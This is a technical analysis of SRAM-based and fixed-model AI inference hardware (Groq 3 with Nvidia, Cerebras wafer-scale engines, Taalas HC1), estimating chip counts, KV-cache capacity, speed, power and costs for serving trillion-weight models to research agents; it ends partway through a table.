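No useful language model fits in the 230 MB of SRAM on one chip, so Groq joins many chips into one machine. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes systems of up to 10,440 of the 14 nm chips. A system of that size would have more than 2 TB of SRAM, and data could cross it in under 3 microseconds.

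The compiler also schedules the links between chips. Messages need no address because the schedule fixes what each chip will receive and on which cycle. This works only if the chips stay synchronised, but each has its own clock, and clocks drift. Neighbouring chips therefore exchange counter values every 256 cycles and correct the difference.

Each chip keeps its weights, and each token's data moves from one group of chips to the next. This requires moving little data. In the open model DeepSeek R1, each token passes between layers as a list of 7,168 numbers, while most layers contain over 11 billion weights.

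How fast one user gets tokens depends on how the compiler divides the work among chips. Suppose a model fills 1,000 Groq 3 chips, uses all its weights for every token, and needs 3.3 microseconds on each chip. If the chips work one after another, each token takes 3.3 ms and the user gets about 300 tokens per second. If groups of 16 chips split each layer and work in parallel, each token takes 0.2 ms and the user gets almost 5,000 tokens per second, not counting the time the chips spend exchanging results.

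Nvidia says that on other systems this exchange can cancel out the gain, because the chips must first set up a link and resolve conflicts with other transfers. A Groq chip starts sending a result as soon as 320 bytes of it are ready, while it computes the rest.

With only one user, most groups of chips are idle, because the next token can't start until the previous one is finished. Keeping every group busy requires many simultaneous users, each needing a KV cache.

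### From 14 nm to Nvidia's roadmap

GlobalFoundries manufactured the first chip. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) recall in *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that Groq advertised a supply chain entirely in the United States, with no processors or packaging from Taiwan and no memory from South Korea. When the design was finished in 2020, Groq's rivals were mostly at 7 nm, so it was about one generation behind. Abts and colleagues tested the chip on image classification, and Groq later adapted the design to language models.

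Groq designed its second chip for Samsung's 4 nm process but never sold it, because the links between chips could not reach their intended speed. Nvidia sells the third chip, LP30, as Groq 3. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed Samsung makes it.

Samsung makes Groq 3 on its 4 nm process, which uses EUV, so the chip would not help a country that cannot buy EUV machines. But it avoids the shortages that limited other AI chips in 2026. Patel and colleagues point out that Samsung's 4 nm lines have spare capacity, unlike TSMC's 3 nm lines, and that a single die without HBM needs no advanced packaging. Nvidia can therefore make Groq chips without making fewer GPUs.

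That advantage may last only one generation. According to the same analysis, Nvidia will make the later LP40 on TSMC's 3 nm process, use a form of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and bond DRAM from SK Hynix directly to the chip. The LP40 would depend on nearly all the suppliers that Groq's first chip avoided.

Nvidia gained control of the roadmap in December 2025, when Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president moved to Nvidia with other staff, while Groq remained an independent company with its own cloud service. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) cites a CNBC report, based mainly on information from one of Groq's investors, that put the price at $20 billion. Patel and colleagues think the deal was structured to avoid an antitrust review that an outright purchase would probably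 have failed.

### How many chips a trillion weights need

A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight. It would need this many Groq chips:

| | Groq 3 | 14 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM per chip | 500 MB | 230 MB |
| Chips to hold 500 GB | 1,000 | about 2,200 |
| Chips per rack | 256 | 72 |
| Racks | 4 | 31 |
| SRAM left over in those racks | 12 GB | 13 GB |
| Extra chips per 128,000-token KV cache | 9 | 20 |

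These are minimum figures. Groq 3 does its arithmetic in 8 bits, and Nvidia plans to add a 4-bit format only in a later version, the LP35. Unless the chip can store 4-bit weights and expand them as it reads them, the model would take twice as much memory and need eight racks. The 14 nm chip has the same problem. Groq rates that chip at 215 watts, so 2,200 of them would draw about 470 kW.

The last row, which uses Epoch AI's 4.5 GB cache for Kimi K2.6, matters most for research agents. The SRAM left over in four Groq 3 racks would hold two such caches. Caches for a hundred agents would need another 900 chips, almost as many as the model itself needs. A model with a more compact cache, such as DeepSeek V4, would suit SRAM much better.

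The caches could also go into DDR5 DRAM, the standard memory for servers. Nvidia lists 12 TB of it in each Groq rack, and Patel and colleagues note that operators can put KV caches there if they want Groq chips to handle all of decode. But each Groq chip reaches the DDR5 through a single link of 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB/s. For a rack of 256 chips, that adds up to 3.2 TB/s, about a five-hundredth of the HBM bandwidth in a Rubin rack. The DDR5 suits the caches of agents that are waiting for a program to finish, but it is too slow for many agents generating text at once.

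### Attention on GPUs, feed-forward layers on Groq chips

Nvidia's solution is to split each layer of the model between two kinds of chip. A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward block consists of the experts.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) counted the weights in seven groups of open models and found that 95% to 99% were in the feed-forward blocks. In DeepSeek R1, each expert has 44 million weights, and most layers have 256 experts. The model's feed-forward blocks have 669 billion weights in total, or 623 GB, which would fill about five Groq racks. Unlike the KV cache, these weights take up the same amount of memory however long the context grows.

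Nvidia pairs Groq racks with its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with 20.7 TB of HBM. The GPUs read the prompt and build the KV cache. The two racks then produce each new token together:

1. The GPUs read the user's KV cache and compute attention for one layer.
2. They send the result, a short list of numbers, to the Groq chips that hold that layer's experts.
3. The Groq chips run the chosen experts and send their result back.
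4. The GPUs start on the next layer.

DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers, so running at 400 tokens per second leaves about 40 microseconds for each round trip, including the computation at both ends. To avoid idle time, the system divides its users into small batches, and the GPUs compute attention for one batch while the Groq chips work on another.

Nvidia describes two other arrangements. In one, GPUs handle only prefill and Groq chips do all the decoding, an arrangement limited by the shortage of space for KV caches. In the other, Groq chips run the small draft model for speculative decoding and GPUs verify the tokens it proposes.

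All three arrangements use GPUs with HBM, and the layer-by-layer split frees little of that memory. The feed-forward blocks of Kimi K2.5 take up 474 GB, about 2% of the HBM in one Rubin rack. Groq announced that its own cloud service would also deploy Groq 3 racks together with Vera Rubin racks.

### Nvidia's 35-fold claim

According to Nvidia, the combined system delivers up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, an older GPU rack. The comparison assumes a trillion-parameter model, a 400,000-token context and 400 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia's product page labels the results as projected performance.

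The speed matters a great deal because 400 tokens per second is close to the older rack's limit. If speculative decoding produces three tokens per step, 400 tokens per second for each user requires a step every 7.5 ms. Epoch AI's fixed delay of 5 ms leaves 2.5 ms, but at the 30% of peak bandwidth that Nvidia systems reach in practice, a GB200 rack takes 2.9 ms just to read 500 GB of weights. It could reach the target only with so few users that many experts went unused and their weights did not have to be read. Almost any newer system would look many times better than a rack serving so few users.

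The figure also doesn't show how much the Groq chips contribute. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports another Nvidia claim, that Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, a newer rack than the GB200. That claim assumes a 140,000-token context, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that the Rubin GPUs could account for much of the factor of 35.

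### The August 2026 benchmark

In August 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a Groq 3 system running Gemma 4 31B, an open model that uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context did not slow generation. Nvidia called this four times faster than the nearest alternative. StorageReview cautions that Nvidia's result came from a private system not yet on the market, while the competing results came from live public services.

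The benchmark is good evidence of speed for a single user. It provides little evidence about the 35-fold claim, because the published results don't include the power draw or the number of users the system could serve at that speed. The benchmarked model is also much smaller than a model with 2 trillion parameters, for which Nvidia has published only a projection. At 8 bits per weight, the smaller model takes up 31 GB, a quarter of one rack's SRAM, which leaves plenty of room for a long KV cache.

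Nvidia says that popular agent tools run at about 60 tokens per second, so 3,431 tokens per second is about 57 times faster. That would make a whole research project 8.6 times faster if it spends 90% of its time generating tokens, and just under twice as fast if it spends half.

### Lower speeds and larger batches

The advantage of the Groq chips shrinks as users accept slower tokens. A rough calculation for Kimi K2.6 with a 400,000-token context shows why. Each user's KV cache would be about 14 GB, and a Rubin rack has 1.6 PB/s of memory bandwidth. Without Groq chips, the GPUs must read 500 GB of weights at every step as well as all the caches. If Groq chips held the weights, the GPUs could spend that time and memory on more users:

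| Speed per user | Extra users at full bandwidth | Extra users at 30% of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens per second | 14% | 71% |
| 50 tokens per second | 2.5% | 5.5% |

At 50 tokens per second per user, each step can last 20 ms and serve hundreds of users. They all share one read of the weights, so removing that read saves little. Most of the memory traffic comes from the KV caches, which stay on the GPUs. The calculation leaves out speculative decoding, the electricity that the Groq racks use, and fixed delays, where Groq chips may help more.

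Large batches also require a lot of arithmetic, and Groq chips have little capacity for it. In the time Groq 3 takes to read each of its 8-bit weights once, it can do the arithmetic for about four tokens. A Rubin GPU with 4-bit weights can do it for more than 500. A whole Groq rack performs about 0.3 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 3.6 quintillion 4-bit operations for a Rubin rack. Groq's links also start sending data quickly, but according to Nvidia this hardly matters with large batches, because sending the data takes so long.

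Patel and colleagues conclude that Groq chips alone are not an economical way to serve tokens at scale, though buyers will pay a premium for the speed. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) reports that Nvidia is targeting users who want 800 to 1,000 tokens per second and will pay more than $100 per million tokens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that Groq chips could make up to a quarter of an installation.

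Most research agents don't need such speeds. A researcher-equivalent averages 28 to 278 tokens per second, which can be split among several slower agents. An operator who wants to run as many agents as possible would do better with large batches on GPUs, and would still need HBM for the agents' KV caches.

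## Models held on whole wafers: Cerebras

Cerebras also keeps models in SRAM, but on far fewer and larger chips than Groq. A trillion weights at 4 bits each fill about 1,000 Groq 3 chips but only about 12 of Cerebras's processors, because each processor takes up most of a wafer. None of Cerebras's three generations uses HBM, and the first two didn't need EUV, so comparing the generations helps to show what an SRAM-heavy design loses without EUV.

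### Why foundries cut wafers up

A lithography machine can print a rectangle of at most 858 mm² at once, so it repeats the same pattern across the wafer. Narrow strips called scribe lines separate the rectangles, and a saw later cuts along them to separate the dies.

Cutting a wafer into dies also limits the damage from defects. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur et al., 2025) assumes one defect per 1,000 mm² on TSMC's 5 nm process. If defects fall at random, 44% of dies the size of an H100 have none, and the foundry can discard the others or sell them with parts switched off. Cerebras's processor covers 46,225 mm², so it would have about 46 defects and about a one in 10^20 chance of having none. Trilogy Systems, co-founded by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, tried to build wafer-scale chips in the 1980s and failed.

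Cerebras and TSMC found a way to run wires across the scribe lines. The wafer holds 84 identical dies in a 12 by 7 grid. The wires at each die's eastern edge meet those at its neighbour's western edge, so all the dies form one network, and signals can pass between them without the transceivers that separately packaged chips need. The finished processor is a 21.5 cm square that uses about 65% of the round wafer.

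### Spare cores

The yield is tolerable because each defect disables very little of the chip. Kundu and colleagues compare a wafer of H100s with Cerebras's third processor, the WSE-3 (Wafer-Scale Engine 3):

| | Wafer of H100s | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip area | 58,608 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Expected defects | 59 | 46 |
| Area of one core | 6.2 mm² | 0.05 mm² |
| Most area that defects can disable | 361 mm² | 2.2 mm² |

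Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras*, written for SemiAnalysis, report that the WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. The network routes data around defective cores. Cerebras also pays for custom masks, the stencils used in lithography, for each batch of wafers, so that the upper layers of wiring bypass that batch's defects. These masks are expensive, but nearly every wafer is usable.

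The calculation by Kundu and colleagues covers only the cores. Memory and wiring take up about half the wafer and need their own spares. Still, 70,000 spare cores for 46 defects is a large margin, and a process with a much higher defect rate could probably make such a chip. In Epoch AI's example for Huawei, where only 12% of 800 mm² dies work, there are about 2.6 defects per 1,000 mm², so a wafer-scale processor would have only about 120 defects to route around. The approach therefore suits a foundry with poor yields, if it can wire the dies together.

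### Power and cooling

The WSE-3 draws about 25 kW at roughly 1 volt, which requires a current of more than 20,000 amperes. If the current entered at the edges, the voltage would drop too far toward the middle. Cerebras therefore supplies power through the face of the wafer, from 84 modules, one for each die. A water-cooled copper plate presses against the other face.

Silicon, copper and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, and across the wafer's 21.5 cm width the difference would crack an ordinary package. Cerebras therefore lets the copper plate slide against the wafer and joins the wafer to its board with a flexible connector. It assembles these parts itself, so it doesn't compete for TSMC's scarce CoWoS packaging.

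Cerebras's systems take in cooling water at about 21°C, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 accepts water at up to 45°C, so an NVL72 operator can do without chillers for more of the year. Cerebras's Oklahoma data centre has a large chiller plant. Each Cerebras system also needs almost three times as much water per kilowatt as the NVL72 design.

### Three engines and the value of EUV

| | WSE-1 | WSE-2 | WSE-3 |
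|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Needs EUV | No | No | Yes |
| Transistors (trillion) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Cores | 400,000 | 850,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 18 GB | 40 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 PB/s | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s |

(Kundu and colleagues give 14 nm for the WSE-1, but other sources agree on 16 nm.)

The step from 16 nm to 7 nm more than doubled the SRAM. The step to 5 nm, which brought in EUV, added only 10% to the SRAM and 5% to the bandwidth, because SRAM cells had almost stopped shrinking. Even so, the 5 nm WSE-3 does twice as much arithmetic as the 7 nm WSE-2. The Next Platform attributes most of that gain to a redesigned maths unit that handles eight numbers at a time instead of four.

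Judged by memory alone, a 7 nm wafer would lose very little today, but arithmetic matters more on a wafer than on a GPU. Xie and colleagues calculate that the WSE-3 can perform only 0.74 operations for each byte it can read. Decode with 8-bit weights takes two operations per byte even for a single user, so arithmetic limits the WSE-3 before bandwidth does. The 7 nm WSE-2 has half the arithmetic and might therefore produce only half as many tokens.

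A designer could put the wider maths unit on a 7 nm wafer, but the unit would take space from the SRAM. About half of the WSE-3 is SRAM, and the rest is mostly logic. According to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*, that logic would cover about 90% of a 7 nm wafer.

I estimate that a 7 nm wafer would have about a tenth less memory than the WSE-3 and up to half its peak output, and would use around 40% more energy per operation. Single-user speed would probably fall by less than half, because some of the time per token is spent moving data between cores and between wafers. I based these estimates on specifications because the 7 nm WSE-2 has little record in inference. The Next Platform reported in March 2024 that Cerebras offered its machines only for training, except to some unnamed government agencies.

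### Twelve wafers for a trillion weights

A trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 GB. A WSE-3 wafer holds 44 GB, so a model of that size needs 12 of them, or 13 WSE-2 wafers, which hold 40 GB each. *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) gives 23 wafers for a model with two trillion weights, which matches the same calculation. Storing the weights at 8 bits would roughly double the count.

Twelve wafers leave 28 GB for KV caches, which is enough for six research agents at Epoch AI's figure of 4.5 GB per 128,000-token context. A hundred agents would need another ten wafers.

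Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, did a similar calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. They found that the model needs at least 20 systems to offer a million-token context, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty systems would cost over $20 million and draw about 1 MW. The model would need far more systems if DeepSeek hadn't made its KV cache so compact.

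Like Groq, Cerebras divides a large model by layers and passes each token's data along, in this case from wafer to wafer. This is called pipeline parallelism, and it suits the WSE-3 because so little data leaves the wafer. A CS-3, the system built around one WSE-3, has only 150 GB/s of external bandwidth, a sixth of what a single Blackwell GPU has to others in its rack. For a model like DeepSeek R1, which passes 7,168 numbers between layers, the transfer times would be roughly as follows:

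| Data to move | Amount per wafer | Time at 150 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| One token's result, at 16 bits per number | 14 KB | 0.1 µs |
| One 128,000-token KV cache, spread over 12 wafers | 375 MB | 2.5 ms |
| All the weights on one wafer | 44 GB | 0.3 s |

The last row shows why the weights must stay on the wafer during decode. A GPU cluster can also split a single layer among many chips, which then exchange data at every layer. The WSE-3's external links are too slow for wafers to do the same.

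Pipelining adds latency, because each transfer on the CS-3 has a fixed delay of about 5 microseconds. This adds 60 microseconds per token with 12 wafers and 200 with 40. At 40 wafers, that delay alone would limit a user to about 5,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding. As with Groq's chips, keeping every wafer busy also requires many users at once. Their requests must be split into at least as many batches as there are wafers, and their KV caches take up SRAM. Xie, Nanos and Kan point out that this defeats much of the purpose of a chip built to run small batches quickly.

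Each CS-3 comes with a server that holds 6 TB of DDR5 memory for KV caches. As in Groq's racks, this memory suits the caches of waiting agents, which the system can reload in a few milliseconds, but not those of agents that are generating text.

SemiAnalysis recorded about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of 96,300 tokens. Nearly half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the longest context that Cerebras's public service supported in May 2026.

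Adding faster links is difficult because all 84 dies must be identical. Cerebras would have to put the link circuits on every die, including those in the middle that can't reach the outside. Cerebras is working on a second wafer with optical links, which it would bond on top of the first. However, the optics are sensitive to heat and would sit directly against a very hot processor.

### What a system costs, and when it beats a GPU

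Xie and colleagues estimated in May that the parts for one CS-3 and its memory server cost $450,000, up from $350,000 before memory prices rose. The processor stores everything in SRAM, but the memory server uses DRAM, so the DRAM shortage still raises the system's cost.

The TSMC wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of that. The custom masks add a lot, the power modules cost nearly as much as TSMC's share, and the cooling is also custom-made. According to the table in *Defying Moore*, a 7 nm wafer costs 20% less than a 5 nm one, which would save about $4,000, or 1% of the total. Using an older node would therefore barely reduce the cost of a system, but it might halve the system's output.

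Estimates of the selling price are less reliable. Kundu and colleagues use $2.5 million, and The Next Platform made the same guess. But in its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras reported a gross margin of 39% for 2025, and a $2.5 million price would imply over 80% on parts alone. Xie and colleagues compare one wafer with about $1 million of other hardware, which seems closer. Using specifications for the B300 as the GPU, their comparison looks like this:

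| About $1 million of hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21 PB/s | 16 petaflops (8- or 16-bit) |
| 50 Groq 3 chips | 25 GB SRAM | 7.5 PB/s | 60 petaflops (8-bit) |
| 16 B300 GPUs | 4,600 GB HBM | 0.13 PB/s | 216 petaflops (4-bit) |

Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3 on the assumption that the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero. Kundu and colleagues used this figure to conclude that the CS-3 does seven times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100. Their figure for the H100 didn't include any skipping, and comparing the two chips on the same basis removes the whole advantage.

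Which hardware is faster depends on the batch size. Single-user decode performs two operations per byte, and at that ratio the 16 GPUs can use only about 0.26 petaflops of their arithmetic. The wafer can in theory use all 16 of its petaflops, about 60 times as much. Each extra user in a batch adds two operations per byte, so the GPUs catch up at about 60 users, or about 200 if they reach only 30% of peak bandwidth. With a mixture-of-experts model, they catch up at a larger batch size, because each expert handles only some of the batch.

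This calculation leaves out KV caches, and including them would favour GPUs. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 CS-3s cost as much as five GB300 racks, which together have nearly 100 times as much memory as the CS-3s. They conclude that the wafer is faster for each user, but GPUs produce more total output.

### CS-4

Cerebras (2026) announced its next system, the CS-4, in August. The CS-4 still uses the 5 nm WSE-3, now called the WSE-3 Turbo, but runs it at about twice the clock speed:

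| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| External bandwidth | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Shortest delay between wafers | 5 µs | 2 µs |
| Power | 23–25 kW | 42–45 kW |

The power figures for the CS-4 come from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 125–135 kW for a rack of three wafers. Doubling the speed for about 1.8 times the power improves efficiency only slightly. Cerebras claims up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, but it doesn't explain how in its announcement, and the faster clock can't account for it.

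Cerebras measured more than 4,400 tokens per second for one user on GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. SemiAnalysis expects nearly 4,000 on leading models, compared with 2,000 on the CS-3 and a realistic 100 on Blackwell GPUs. In May it had predicted less than 1,000 on the CS-3 for a model with over a trillion weights and a million-token context. The higher figures are still forecasts for models of that size.

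For research, the CS-4 shortens the wait for each token but doesn't increase the number of long-context agents a wafer can hold. Its larger improvement may be in cost, since SemiAnalysis expects the parts for each wafer to cost about as much as before. The clock increase shows how much speed better power and cooling can add without a new process node. They could probably speed up a 7 nm wafer too, though its transistors would produce more heat at a given speed.

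### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI signed a contract in December 2025 for 750 MW of Cerebras capacity, for delivery between 2026 and 2028. At 25 kW per wafer, that would power at most 30,000 wafers. Cerebras values the contract at more than $20 billion. OpenAI can buy another 1.25 GW, and the two companies have agreed to design future models and hardware together.

The contract is strong evidence of demand for fast tokens but weaker evidence that wafers produce them cheaply. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received the right to buy 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. Those shares would be worth $6.2 billion at the IPO price of $185, though OpenAI can buy many of them only if it expands the contract to 2 GW.

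OpenAI began with a small model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it released in February 2026. The model writes code on Cerebras systems at up to 2,000 tokens per second. According to Xie and colleagues, it has the same architecture as GPT-OSS-120B and is less than a tenth the size of the full GPT-5.3-Codex. At the time, they thought wafers could serve only relatively small models economically.

By August OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models, on the CS-3. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras used GPT-5.6 Sol to show how a large model passes through the system. SemiAnalysis expects OpenAI to limit the model to a 256,000-token context on Cerebras, instead of its full million, to save SRAM. The deployment shows that wafers can run a leading model, but neither OpenAI nor Cerebras has published the cost.

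Other customers have followed. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a deal with Microsoft in November. Supply is less certain because Cerebras depends on TSMC's 5 nm process, and TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm for Nvidia (Burke).

### Mixed systems and the return of HBM

Prefill is a poor use of a wafer because a single B300 has almost as much peak arithmetic throughput as a WSE-3, though at lower precision, and costs a small fraction as much. Cerebras has therefore begun to pair its systems with other companies' chips, which handle prefill and send the KV cache to the wafers.

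The first of these partners was Amazon's cloud division, AWS, whose Trainium3 chips handle prefill under an agreement announced in March 2026. AMD agreed to supply its Helios racks for the same purpose, and in November Cerebras put a version with AMD's Instinct GPUs into service. On December 1, Nvidia announced that its GB300 racks would do prefill for CS-3s, with Vera Rubin racks, the CS-4 and the future CS-5 to follow in 2027.

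Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that adding AMD's GPUs raised throughput per megawatt fivefold without slowing token generation. If the gain came entirely from freeing up time on the wafers, the wafers must previously have spent at least four-fifths of their time processing prompts. Talpade works for Cerebras, and the result comes from one afternoon's traffic on GPT-OSS-120B. Research agents that keep their KV caches would probably gain less, because they have less prompt text to process.

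The right mix of hardware is also hard to choose. Xie and colleagues warn that operators fix the ratio of prefill chips to decode chips when they buy them, while the workload keeps changing. Reasoning models increased decode work, and agents that reuse cached text then reduced prefill work. Nvidia's design with Cerebras partly addresses this, because operators can move idle GPUs to other work.

These mixed systems bring back HBM, since the chips from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon all use it. One GB300 rack has about 20 TB of HBM, as much as the SRAM on 450 wafers. Cerebras also plans to add DRAM to its own processor. ServeTheHome reports that the CS-6 will have DRAM stacked on the wafer, which would leave more of the silicon for arithmetic.

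Prefill doesn't have to use HBM, however. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which SMIC makes without EUV, probably handles prefill without HBM. A system that paired such chips with 7 nm wafers for decode could avoid both HBM and EUV, but nobody has announced one. Such a system would still have to fit the weights and every active agent's KV cache into 40 GB of SRAM per wafer.

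## Fixed-model chips, computing inside memory, and ordinary DRAM

SRAM uses six transistors per bit so that the chip can rewrite the bit at any moment. The weights of a finished model never change, so a chip can store them much more compactly in its wiring. Taalas, a start-up founded in Toronto in 2023, has built such a chip, the HC1. It holds all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The Groq 3 chip is about the same size and uses a newer process, but holds only about 1 billion weights at 4 bits each.

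### Weights in the wiring

A foundry builds a chip's transistors first, then adds layers of metal wiring on top, using masks to print each layer's pattern. In a mask ROM, a type of read-only memory, the stored value depends on where the metal connects to the transistors, and it is fixed once the chip is made.

In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and does the multiplication. Taalas keeps the method secret. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so one plausible method is to calculate all 16 products of an incoming number once, put them on shared wires, and use each weight's metal connection to select one.

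Taalas lists 53 billion transistors for the HC1, on 815 mm² of silicon. By Bajic's description, the weights would need only 8 billion of them. Much of the rest is SRAM, which holds whatever has to change, namely the KV cache and small adapters. An adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) adds a correction to a fixed layer:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Here *x* is the input, *W* is the large matrix fixed in metal, and *A* and *B* are the adapter's thin matrices, held in SRAM. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter is 16 numbers wide, *A* and *B* together have 131,000 numbers, while *W* has 16.8 million. The adapter is large enough to tune the model for a task, but far too small to hold a newly trained model.

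Users can also set the context length, but the SRAM limits it. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers in its KV cache for every token. If all the other 45 billion transistors were SRAM cells, they would hold about 940 MB, or 14,000 tokens at 8 bits per number. The real limit must be well below that, while coding agents already average 25,000 input tokens.

Taalas changes only two metal layers of its design to make a chip for a new model. The Next Platform reports that the company and TSMC can go from a model's weights to working cards in two months. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* compares this with six months for a more thorough redesign.

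The HC1 needs no HBM, advanced packaging or liquid cooling, but it is made on TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses EUV for some layers. The design probably doesn't depend on EUV, since SMIC's N+3 process is about as dense without it. On a process without EUV, however, changing two layers might require more than two new masks.

### What the HC1 has demonstrated

Taalas reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives about 230 tokens per second for Nvidia's H200 on the same model, 609 for Groq and 1,936 for Cerebras.

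Outside testers have confirmed the speed on short questions, using Taalas's public chatbot. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions, according to the chatbot's own counter. These informal trials didn't test power, cost or long contexts.

The Next Platform quotes Bajic as saying that a card draws about 200 W. At 17,000 tokens per second, that is 12 millijoules (mJ) per token, or 15 mJ based on each card's share of the 2,500 W drawn by a ten-card server.

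Bajic claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of existing systems, but its advantage over a busy GPU is probably much smaller. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 implies about 180 mJ per output token on a GPU. Kimi uses four times as many weights per token as the Llama model, so the equivalent figure for Llama is about 45 mJ, including the energy to read eight input tokens for each output token.

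The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, puts the cost at $0.0075 per million tokens. A card running continuously would generate 536 billion tokens a year, at a cost of about $4,000.

The HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers to save space. Bajic concedes that this makes the model somewhat worse than it is on GPUs, and The Kaitchup says it "clearly impacts model quality", but neither gives a test score. The second-generation chip, the HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

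### From a small model to a leading one

Taalas expects its next generation of chips to hold 20 billion weights each. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would then need 34 chips, which is close to The Next Platform's guess of around 35 cards. A model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips, compared with 1,000 Groq 3 chips.

The published results include no demonstration of such a system. The figures for DeepSeek R1, 12,000 tokens per second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens, come from a simulation. At $4,000 per card per year, 34 cards serving one user at that speed would cost about 36 cents per million tokens. The 7.6-cent figure therefore requires about five users at once, or much cheaper cards.

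The dense wiring solves the storage problem for weights, but research agents' KV caches would soon fill the SRAM. A 7 nm version of Groq's chip might have 350 MB of SRAM. If each of the 50 Taalas chips had that much, together they could hold fewer than four caches of 4.5 GB, the size Epoch AI calculates for Kimi K2.6 at 128,000 tokens.

GPUs could hold the caches instead. AMD (2026) announced in August that it was buying Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. If those GPUs store the caches, as Nvidia's GPUs do in its systems with Groq chips, the combined system will need HBM.

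AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17 for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions Taalas has yet to meet. The price shows that AMD takes the idea seriously, but chief executive Lisa Su expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*.

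### How quickly a fixed chip repays its masks

The main objection to fixed-model chips is that researchers want the newest model, while the chip is tied to an old one. The Next Platform argued in February that major releases were coming further apart, which would give each chip a longer useful life. The Next Web wrote after the AMD deal that new models arrive almost monthly, and that description fits 2026 better. Because a chip takes two months to produce, its model could be out of date before anyone uses it.

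Whether a fixed-model chip still pays depends on the cost of customising it. Taalas has published no mask prices, but its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising the chips for it. At that ratio, customising the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million. Each of the 34 chips for DeepSeek R1 holds a different part of the model and needs two masks of its own, so $10 million would allow about $150,000 for each of the 68 masks.

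Suppose that GPUs can serve such a model for $1 per million output tokens when the cards start work, and that the fixed chips cost 7.6 cents, as in the simulation. The chips then save 92 cents per million tokens and recover the $10 million after 10.8 trillion tokens. A set of 34 chips serving five users would write about 158 billion tokens a month:

- One set would take 69 months to repay the masks.
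- Ten sets would take seven months.
- Thirty sets would take 2.3 months.

Thirty sets is close to the smallest practical order. A wafer has room for about 70 chips of this size, and at a typical defect rate about 30 work. One wafer of each of the 34 designs would therefore make about 30 sets. Those sets would generate 160 billion tokens a day, less than 1% of Denain and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI in 2025.

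The saving would shrink as better models and chips appeared. If it shrinks as fast as the cost of a given level of AI performance, about 19% a month by Epoch AI's estimate, and *P* is the number of months it would take to repay the masks at the initial rate, the actual number of months is

T = −ln(1 − 0.21P) / 0.21

| Months to repay at the initial rate | Months to repay as the saving shrinks |
|---|---|
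| 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
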